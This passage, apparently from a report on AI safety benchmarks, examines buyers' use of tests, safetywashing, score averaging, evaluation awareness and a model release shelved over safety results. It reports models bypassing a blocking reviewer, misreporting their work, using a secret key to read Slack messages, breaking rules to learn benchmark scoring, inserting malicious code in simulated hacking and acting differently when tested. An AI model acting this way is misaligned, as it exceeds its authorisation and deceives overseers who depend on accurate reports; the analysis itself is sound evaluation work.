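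Some benchmarks also fit products better than others. Developers of speech recognition were happy with public benchmarks because these measure how many words a system gets wrong, which is close to what its users care about. Refusal tests should also have fewer problems with fit, since they carry over between products more easily than fairness tests do.

### Why a low score matters more than a high one

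Hardy and colleagues found that a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it accepted. A research engineer said a very bad result could be a "hammer blow" to a project.

Giving a safety benchmark low priority makes sense if a product has to meet many requirements and the benchmark covers only one. Suppose a hospital chatbot has ten requirements and an independent 90% chance of meeting each. Before any testing, the chance that it meets all ten is 35% (0.9¹⁰). If it fails the requirement that the benchmark covers, the hospital can reject it immediately. If it passes, the chance rises only to 39% (0.9⁹), because the other nine are untested.

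The interviews provide less evidence that low scores stop launches. The engineer who spoke of a hammer blow worked in research. The software developer who disliked MMLU said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Hardy and colleagues labelled 18 passages in the transcripts as being about comparing models in a standardised way and only three as being about whether to use a model for a particular purpose.

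Managers may also underestimate the influence of a test they use only to rule models out. If all four models on a shortlist have a HELM Safety mean above 0.90, the scores probably won't eliminate any of them. A manager could then truthfully say that safety benchmarks had no effect on her choice, even though she would have dropped a model that scored 0.60.

### Which questions can a public benchmark answer?

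A hypothetical energy supplier wants an agent to answer customers' questions by chat. The agent can look up bills, meter readings and tariffs but can't change them.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) says that safety benchmarks are usually lists of unsafe requests. These lists largely answer the first question in the table, and other public tests help with the next three.

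| Safety question | What public benchmarks can show | What the supplier has to test itself |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agent help with a crime or write abuse if asked? | Most of the answer, from tests such as HarmBench | Whether its own instructions and filters change the result |
| Will it refuse harmless questions? | How often the model refuses questions that only sound harmful (XSTest) | Whether it answers "How do I cut off the gas?" |
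| Will it obey instructions hidden in text that it reads? | How often the model falls for known tricks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent) | Whether a customer can hide an instruction in a note on a meter reading |
| Will it invent a tariff or promise a refund? | How often the model guesses when it doesn't know (AA-Omniscience) | Whether its answers match the current tariffs and refund rules |
| Will it show one customer's bills to another? | Very little | Whether it checks identities, and whether the software limits it to one account |
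| What will it do if someone writes "I can smell gas"? | Almost nothing | Whether it immediately gives the right emergency number |
| Can it change an account? | Nothing | Whether the database rejects its attempts |

If it works, read-only access deals with the last question and prevents the agent from issuing wrong refunds. It doesn't help when a customer reports a smell of gas, which may be the most dangerous problem the agent ever hears about. A manager could reasonably give HarmBench low priority here if she has tested what the agent says about gas leaks.

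Local tests have limits too. If the supplier simulates 300 conversations in which someone asks for a neighbour's bill, and the agent never reveals one, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is still about 1%. If 20,000 people tried this, as many as 200 might succeed. The supplier would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to show that the rate was below 0.01%, and even then only if the simulated customers behaved like real ones. The supplier would do better to make the software withhold other customers' bills from the agent.

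Some organisations test locally on a large scale. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two chatbots intended for the public. The testers wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to produce another 33,600 from them. The tests revealed risks that developers could address before release, and people who had worried about attacks became more confident in the products. This is the team's account of its own work, but it shows that an organisation can care enough about safety to build a benchmark instead of relying on a public one.

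### Even benchmark developers use other methods

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks. They held the interviews between November 2025 and January 2026. Four interviewees worked in industry and one in academia, and their work covered evaluation methods, mental health, bias and toxicity, wellbeing, and differences in people's values.

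None of the practitioners used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, records of how people used their products, and user feedback. They could adapt these methods as products and users changed, whereas a published benchmark usually stays the same.

The interviewees also didn't know whether other people used the benchmarks they had published. One had put his on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether any developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it, but without feedback he had little reason to. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and the others had no plans to do so. The lack of feedback may help explain the poor fit, since developers can't easily make a benchmark more useful without knowing how it performs in practice.

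Five interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. If 30% of benchmark developers in industry used published safety benchmarks, a random sample of four would include none of them 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The sample also wasn't random, because Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media. Benchmark developers know the weaknesses of benchmarks unusually well, so other practitioners may have different reasons for ignoring the same tests. A retailer's software team, for example, might never have heard of them.

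### When people disagree about harm

The academic interviewee had built a mental-health benchmark and found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring their answers closer together.

Disagreement can have a large effect even when raters agree most of the time. Imagine two raters who each call 10% of a chatbot's replies unsafe and who agree on 90% of all replies. That sounds good, but they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

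κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

well short of the 1 that perfect agreement would give. The two raters both call the same 5% of replies unsafe, and each also flags another 5% that the other considers safe. The chatbot's violation rate is therefore 5% if both raters have to object and 15% if one objection is enough.

The developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how to treat low agreement among raters. One saw it as a flaw that benchmark developers have to fix before a test can be valid. Another thought it reflected real differences between people, since stereotypes in Western countries may not exist elsewhere, and wanted benchmarks to represent more points of view. Li and colleagues also note that uncertainty about labels was disclosed for 94% of the safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review. Benchmark developers often handle this uncertainty by leaving out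 cases on which raters disagree too much. This makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it removes the borderline cases that a company most needs help with.

Disagreement clearly troubles people who build safety benchmarks, but there is much less evidence that it deters potential users. The product and policy staff in Hardy and colleagues' study mainly complained that tests were irrelevant. A company can also settle disagreements for its own purposes by writing a policy, as the research scientist's company did. The public score then doesn't fit the company's policy because it reflects someone else's, so this explanation partly overlaps with the first.

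Developers may still prioritize a subject when people disagree about what is harmful. Reuel and colleagues interviewed people involved in evaluating AI models, and one said that companies heavily prioritize testing for sensitive content, such as hate speech. What counts as offensive varies between cultures, but another interviewee found such content easier to define and measure once the evaluator had chosen a culture.

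### Permissions, human review and the provider

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied limited their agents to reading data, and many had people check the output. These teams may feel less need for benchmarks, but the study doesn't show whether they would have used more benchmarks without these safeguards.

Hardy and colleagues' interviewees agreed that benchmarks can't replace human evaluation. One policy researcher valued trying models himself because he could still do so with new kinds of model, whereas today's benchmarks might soon be obsolete. But developers did most of this human evaluation on their own models, and many interviewees said that paying other people to do it was expensive.

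According to Reuel and colleagues, companies that adopt a model commonly use the developer's reported results instead of running their own tests, partly because this requires no computing. Such a company may give safety benchmarks low priority because it considers them the developer's job, even though it still depends on the results. Those results can arrive too late to help. For example, OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

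All three safeguards can fail. OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. An employee can stop a wrong refund before the money leaves, but a customer in a live chat will usually see a reply before any reviewer does. Without access to a supplier's software, the provider can't test how a model applies that supplier's identity checks.

Managers do not seem to think these safeguards have solved the problem. In a 2025 survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 62% of respondents named security and risk as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale.

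### Do teams lack knowledge or money?

The same survey asked business leaders about obstacles to responsible AI. It covered several regions but not China. Stanford HAI reports these results:

| Main obstacle | To responsible AI, 2024 | To responsible AI, 2025 | To fully scaled agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% | No figure |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% | 34% |
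| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% | 38% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Lack of support from executives | 16% | 14% | 9% |
| Concerns about security and risk | No figure | No figure | 62% |

Lack of knowledge ranked first and lack of money second among obstacles to responsible AI, but responsible AI covers much more than benchmarks. A manager might tick "knowledge" because her staff don't understand data-protection law, even if they run HarmBench every week.

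Other evidence counts against this explanation, at least for public tests. Hardy and colleagues found that practitioners generally considered benchmarks easy to use, and SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts. Among companies with at least $30 billion in annual revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. Such companies can afford to run a few public benchmarks.

To build a local test, though, the energy supplier would need realistic customer conversations, people who understand gas safety and someone to judge the answers. Several of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees said that other people underestimate how hard good benchmarks are to build. A shortage of skills and money could explain why a small company has no test of its own. But if that shortage were the main problem, the company should find cheap public tests more attractive.

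### What does a company gain by publishing?

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in autumn 2025: five at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The interviews, like the rest of the study, were about social impacts rather than safety as a whole.

An interviewee at a for-profit company said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The same person said the company gave bias less attention because of the political climate. Another interviewee said that companies leave environmental costs out of what they publish because they don't want to look bad.

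Practitioners give sensitive content high priority, which shows that commercial pressure can also encourage testing. A university researcher explained that companies worry about their reputations and already treat toxic output as a business risk, whereas bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. A slightly higher error rate for one group of customers is much harder to notice than a screenshot of a chatbot praising a dictator, which can spread in an hour.

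Some business leaders believe that responsible AI benefits their companies. The AI Index and McKinsey survey recorded opinions about companies' own policies, but it did not measure what anyone earned by publishing a benchmark score. In that survey, 30% said their policies had increased customers' trust, 28% said they had improved business results, and 20% saw no significant effect. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) also argues that trust helps companies get value from AI because people keep using it.

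Low returns from publication also explain developers' behaviour better than they explain buyers' priorities. The energy supplier has no model to advertise, so it wouldn't normally publish a HarmBench score. Low returns affect it indirectly, because it has less reason to look for comparable results when developers publish fewer of them.

Some practitioners suspect that publishing benchmark results serves companies as advertising. The venture capitalist in Hardy and colleagues' study compared public benchmarking to propaganda, and a developer Li and colleagues interviewed saw safety benchmarks as part of companies' public relations. If they are right, companies do benefit commercially from publishing, which gives buyers a reason to trust the results less.

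### Low regard for benchmarks or for safety?

Someone who distrusts safety benchmarks may still care a great deal about safety. A research scientist in Hardy and colleagues' study developed tests for safety-relevant features, but he got nervous when colleagues wanted to launch a product based on a benchmark. He wanted test users and case studies as well. Similarly, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, acknowledges that people could use its criticisms of safety benchmarks to argue against safety evaluation, but says it aims to improve it.

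The AI Index and McKinsey survey also suggests that many companies act on risks, whatever they think of benchmarks. In it, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, and 71% were actively reducing it. For cybersecurity, the figures were 72% and 61%.

But companies don't act on every risk they recognise. In the survey, 44% of respondents considered unintended or autonomous actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29% were actively reducing it. This was the largest gap for any of the 15 risks covered. Distrust of benchmarks can't fully explain it, since companies could have used permissions, human review or their own tests instead.

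To tell the two attitudes apart, a researcher would have to ask what a team does instead of using public benchmarks. One energy supplier might ignore HarmBench but test how its agent responds to reports of gas leaks, attempts to see a neighbour's bill and hidden instructions. Another might ignore HarmBench and run no such tests, on the grounds that its agent only reads data. Both would rank safety benchmarks last, but only the first could name a test result that would make it delay the launch.

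## Would adding safety tests to a general suite measure safety?

If models' scores on a safety test simply rise with their capability, adding the test to a general suite reveals little about safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how often this happens. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer might train a larger model and advertise its higher truthfulness score as progress on safety.

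### Do safety scores follow capability?

Ren and colleagues began by giving every model a single capability score. They took its results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, two mathematics tests and a medical exam, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. If *B* is the table of rescaled results, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

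capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.

Among 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues then expressed every safety result so that a higher number meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order, and −1 if the rankings are reversed. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with the capability score is in that range looks much like another capability test. The researchers called correlations below 0.40 low.

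| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Adversarial NLI | Draws correct inferences from tricky texts | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 0.78 |
| BBQ, if the passage reveals the answer | Finds the answer despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
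| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resists the attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, if the passage doesn't reveal the answer | Says that it can't tell | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
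| WMDP | Lacks dangerous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability, but that share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They included GPQA and QuALITY because researchers had used both in experiments on supervising advanced AI, though most people would call them science and reading tests. They also included Adversarial NLI, which Epoch AI counts towards its capability index. Someone adding a safety test to a suite would more likely choose a jailbreak test, and scores on those tests did not rise with capability.

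The correlations also depend on which models the researchers compared. All 26 had open weights and ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. A buyer usually compares models that are much closer in capability. In the simplest statistical model, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.32 if capability varies only a quarter as much. A truthfulness test may therefore separate three leading models in a way their capability scores don't, provided the differences are more than noise.

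More capable models do worse on WMDP, so a developer can't score better just by training a bigger model, and Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing. But the correlation is strong enough that a model's capability predicts its rank on WMDP about as well as its rank on QuALITY. Readers of a capability index would therefore learn little from the addition of WMDP, except about models from which a developer had deliberately removed dangerous knowledge.

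### What newer studies found

A limited search found no direct replication or rebuttal, but two studies from 2026 tested similar ideas on newer models.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks, grouped by what each is meant to test. Reasoning tests ranked the models in similar orders, as did knowledge tests. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked them differently, and some pairs of refusal tests or bias tests had correlations near or below zero. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The main findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

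This partly supports Ren and colleagues. The clearest exceptions are refusal and over-refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. An evaluator can't infer either refusal rate from a capability score.

The study also casts doubt on BBQ, which makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety mean and is often the only bias test that developers report for new commercial models. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Ren and colleagues' results suggest reporting the two halves of BBQ separately, since one rises with capability and the other falls.

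How a test is scored can affect model rankings more than what it tests. Two benchmarks that both used a language model as a judge tended to rank models similarly, even if one tested refusals and the other tested something else. A safety test added to a suite might therefore partly measure how well models write answers that a judge model scores highly.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran up to 22 models on four tests of agent safety. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. How closely its results tracked capability depended on the scoring formula. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while the share of safe records correctly labelled safe correlated at only 0.16.

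R-Judge's official score is even harder to interpret. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

2π/(1 + π) = 2 × 0.527/1.527 ≈ 0.69.

Five of 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

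Wang and colleagues also found evidence that a safety score can add information beyond capability. Capability was almost uncorrelated with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08), but scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance after adjustment for capability. The 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and some correlation was to be expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

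They call their analyses exploratory, and one of their early results shows why. With seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting a capability correlation with every new safety benchmark, but a correlation based on only seven models would be almost useless.

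### Should a suite leave out tests that follow capability?

Truthfulness is worth measuring even if it improves as models become more capable. If better models invent fewer drug doses, the number they still invent matters to the people who take the drugs. Similarly, a hospital should keep recording deaths even though patients' survival rates probably rise with their surgeons' skill.

Ren and colleagues' advice is mainly about research. They argue that if larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. That is reasonable, but a clinic has to decide whether this year's model is truthful enough. It can't decide that from a ranking, because a correlation of 0.81 could occur whether all the models were excellent or all were dangerous.

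A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that gave models random scores would also have no correlation. A suite's maintainers therefore need other evidence that a test measures safety, such as agreement with a different test of the same behaviour.

### What averaging does to a safety score

Suppose an index has ten equally weighted tests, nine of capability and one of safety. Model A scores 80 on every capability test and 90 on safety. Model B scores 84 on every capability test and 60 on safety.

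A: (9 × 80 + 90)/10 = 81.0

B: (9 × 84 + 60)/10 = 81.6

B leads despite scoring 30 points lower on safety, because its small advantage in capability counts nine times. A would come first if its safety lead exceeded 36 points, or if the maintainers raised the safety test's weight above 11.8% (4/34). If the safety test had the 5% weight that Artificial Analysis gives its office-automation test, A would need a lead of more than 76 points.

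Real differences in safety scores are often smaller than 30 points. Most HELM Safety means are between 0.90 and 0.98, so at a weight of 10%, a model at the top of that range would gain only 0.8 index points over one at the bottom. The maintainers could truthfully say that their index included safety, but the ranking would stay almost the same.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
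| Average of all ten tests | 81.0 | 81.6 | B |
| Capability, with a minimum safety score of 70 | 80 | Excluded | A |
| Capability, with a minimum safety score of 50 | 80 | 84 | B |
| Separate scores | Capability 80, safety 90 | Capability 84, safety 60 | Depends on the user |

With a minimum safety score, extra capability can't make up for poor safety. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat safety as a hard constraint. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and choosing 50 or 70 changes the winner here. Once a model passes, the rule also gives its developer no reason to improve safety further.

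Chance also matters more near a cut-off. If a model would give safe answers to 72% of all possible prompts, it has about a 29% chance of scoring below a 70% cut-off on a test with 100 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the chance falls to about 7%.

With separate scores, the maintainer doesn't have to choose a weight or a cut-off, and an airline and a games company can reach different decisions from the same data. But readers may look only at the capability score, as they could after Stanford moved safety to its own leaderboard. A maintainer could reduce this risk by showing the two scores side by side and letting users set their own minimum safety score.

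These rules don't help if the suite uses the wrong safety test. In Wang and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.78 on AgentHarm and GPT-4o scores 0.47. On InjecAgent, which tests resistance to planted instructions, GPT-4o scores 0.90 and Llama scores 0.35. Choosing AgentHarm for the ten-test index would raise Llama by 3.1 points relative to GPT-4o, while choosing InjecAgent would raise GPT-4o by 5.5 points relative to Llama. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the task.

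### When one kind of safety costs another

Improving one property can make another worse, which complicates the obvious remedy of including several safety tests and averaging them. Stanford HAI reports that in recent experiments, training techniques meant to improve one dimension of responsible AI consistently damaged others, with gains in privacy reducing fairness and gains in safety reducing accuracy. It adds that no framework exists for deciding between these dimensions.

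The law firm Burges Salmon, in its summary of the index, gives the example of differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that nobody can identify an individual's data. A simplified case suggests why this might make a model less fair. If a statistician adds or subtracts about 50 from every count, a count of 10,000 people is off by about 0.5%, but a count of 100 is off by about 50%. Training is more complicated than counting, but a model also has fewer examples to learn from when a group is small.

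These findings concern particular training techniques, so they don't show that every improvement involves a trade-off. A company can improve privacy without retraining the model, for example by using software to stop an agent from opening other customers' accounts.

An average can hide a trade-off. If a new technique raises a model's privacy score from 70 to 85 and lowers its fairness score from 70 to 55, the average stays at 70. The same can happen when a more cautious model scores better on refusing harmful requests but worse on answering harmless ones.

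### Would a model behave the same way outside the test?

A model may recognise that it is in a test and act differently. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's prompts as tests, the evaluator will measure a violation rate of 2.8%. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in real use will be almost 10%.

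Even if the prompts are secret, a model might still detect that it is being tested from clues such as an unusually tidy request or a company in the scenario that has no history.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a benchmark was scoring them, and they broke rules to find out how the scoring worked. Evaluators therefore can't assume that test results always make a model look safer than it is, though one incident isn't enough to tell which effect is more common.

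*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes experiments that compare a model's behaviour in monitored and unmonitored conditions. They insist that claims about models recognising tests include explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. This is useful because "the model noticed the test in 30% of cases" means little unless readers know which cases the researchers chose and how they decided that the model had noticed.

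### Do answers predict actions?

Some safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence of how safe AI agents are. In one widely cited test, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing a child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. A model could pass by knowing which answer people want.

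Using such answers to judge agents requires two assumptions. The first is that a model's answers match its behaviour once a developer has connected it to tools and a stream of information. The second is that its behaviour in one situation carries over to others, which may fail if the model recognises tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first, and point to four differences:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might state that a company will replace the model tomorrow, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to pick up the news from a chatty email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would ask the question.
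- **Outputs.** The questionnaire offers a few answers, whereas an agent can run any command that its tools allow.
- **Interaction.** An agent sees the result of each action and can respond to it.
- **Internal processing.** The software around an agent structures its reasoning and planning.

They concede that their case is preliminary and the question still open. The ODCV-Bench results support their case, since models in that benchmark rated their own rule-breaking as unethical. Wang and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between R-Judge, which tests how models judge other agents' actions, and AgentHarm, which tests what models do themselves. That result is also consistent with the case, but the two benchmarks cover different risks, so the gap between judging and acting may explain only part of it.

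The critique applies much less to a test like HarmBench when the product is a chatbot. If a chatbot writes a threatening message during the test, the evaluator has seen the harmful behaviour itself. The critique applies fully to ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young class as questionnaires. Ren and colleagues treat MACHIAVELLI as a test of how models tend to behave, but its negative correlation with capability may not hold for agents with real tools.

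### The case for separate layers

Ulurmak and Kurban propose reporting three kinds of evidence separately: capability, robustness of behaviour, and governance disclosure, meaning what a developer reveals about its model and lets others check. They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The more developers optimise a score, the less anyone can assume that what it is meant to measure has improved too. A single safety score would make that difference harder to spot, and could let thorough disclosure compensate for weak resistance to jailbreaks.

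They illustrate the proposal with an audit of ten models, based on system cards, safety reports and independent evaluations. They call the results exploratory and don't use them to rank the models. They found no broad safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently to all ten, so a buyer can't yet use the layers to identify the safest model.

An audit of published documents also can't show whether people choose better when they see separate layers. The argument rests mainly on reasoning, though the evidence on correlations supports it. Capability and resistance to jailbreaks can diverge, and model B's lead over model A shows how easily an average hides this.

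Three layers are probably too few, however, because a single score for behaviour would still combine refusal with over-refusal, and AgentHarm with InjecAgent. Ulurmak and Kurban call for evaluators to fix the number of attack attempts in advance, which would help with part of the problem. A suite could then show how often a model resists a single attempt and how often it resists 100 attempts, alongside its rate of unnecessary refusals and the share of tasks in which it breaks a rule as an agent.

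## When do safety results affect releases, purchases or legal duties?

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal safety tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was the successor to GPT-6 Astra and had been due to appear in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex in October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, considered this a rare step for a major AI company.

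### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised, or for telling them what work it had done, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations. These may be Jain's two areas of concern rather than two individual tests.

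OpenAI already had tests for both areas. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

- In one test, an automatic reviewer has just blocked an agent's action. GPT-5.6 Sol retried the action or bypassed the reviewer in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.
- In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.
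- When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees with each model and found 34 serious overreaches by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, 100 similar tasks in a public benchmark would have only about a 6% chance of producing even one serious overreach. A developer with a large collection of real tasks can therefore detect changes that a small public test would miss.

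The published accounts don't show that OpenAI used these tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, or that a public benchmark played any part in the decision. They also give no scores, number of runs or pass mark, so an outsider can't tell how often the model exceeded its authority.

OpenAI evidently didn't require perfect behaviour for release. It released GPT-6 Astra even though the model tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs in one test. The UK AI Security Institute had also found worrying behaviour in simulated hacking exercises, such as attempts to slip malicious code into open-source software outside the task. GPT-6 Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so the Institute couldn't tell how it would behave in reality.

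OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra partly by its improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra. The standard for release may therefore depend at least partly on how a model compares with its predecessor. If GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to get around the warning in 30% of runs, for example, it would have been worse than GPT-6 Astra (19%) but much better than GPT-5.6 Sol (64%). A model that was too risky to release in October might thus have been a clear improvement in August.

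Other pressures make it hard to say how much the test results mattered. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after agents exceeded their instructions, and its chief executive had joined calls for a slowdown. The same scores might not have stopped a release a year earlier. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes the decision as a cancellation, while Siasat's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* describes it as a delay.

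GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent and could reportedly complete more difficult tasks without human help. Because persistence helps a model finish tasks, it might well have ranked above its predecessor on a capability index. But this persistence was closely connected to the quality that kept the model from being released. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and preventing "laziness" when it meets an obstacle.

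### When a high score triggers safeguards

OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability under a different rule. Its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
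- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at this level. One piece of evidence, though not a conclusive one, was its 100% score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the benchmark's material might have been in the model's training data. ExploitBench also tests whether a model can exploit *known* flaws, so even an uncontaminated 100% wouldn't show that the model could find unknown ones.

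OpenAI therefore built a private test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested GPT-6 Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. OpenAI based the designation on all this evidence.

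On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, even before it confirmed the designation on September 1. It released the model two days later. The designation doesn't explain all of the delay, because a two-week pause in some training followed the Hugging Face incident.

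The resulting safeguards affect customers as well as attackers. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. It also monitors the model for unauthorised actions. This monitoring can stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's API will stop. A company that wants an agent to work on its accounts overnight should test for such interruptions before buying.

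OpenAI measured the published hacking scores with the special access it offers to defenders, so the scores don't describe the product that most of these customers get. A high ExploitBench score raises a model's position in Epoch AI's capability index, but OpenAI treated such a score as one reason to restrict access.

### Testing, publishing and comparing

A legal duty to test doesn't necessarily give buyers comparable results. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether their models help with hacking. One developer runs 50 exercises of its own and reports a success rate of 30% to the regulator. Another runs 200 harder exercises and reports 10%. Both have complied, but nobody can tell from these results which model is better at hacking. Even if the law also required them to publish the results, buyers couldn't compare the models unless both developers had run the same version of the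 same test, with the same tools and number of attempts.

The EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act create different combinations of these duties:

| Rules | Who must follow them | Duty to test | Duty to publish | Required benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | No general duty to publish safety results | None |
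| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that sign it | Yes, in more detail | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | None |
| California's Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Indirectly, through their own published safety framework | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | None |

### What EU law requires

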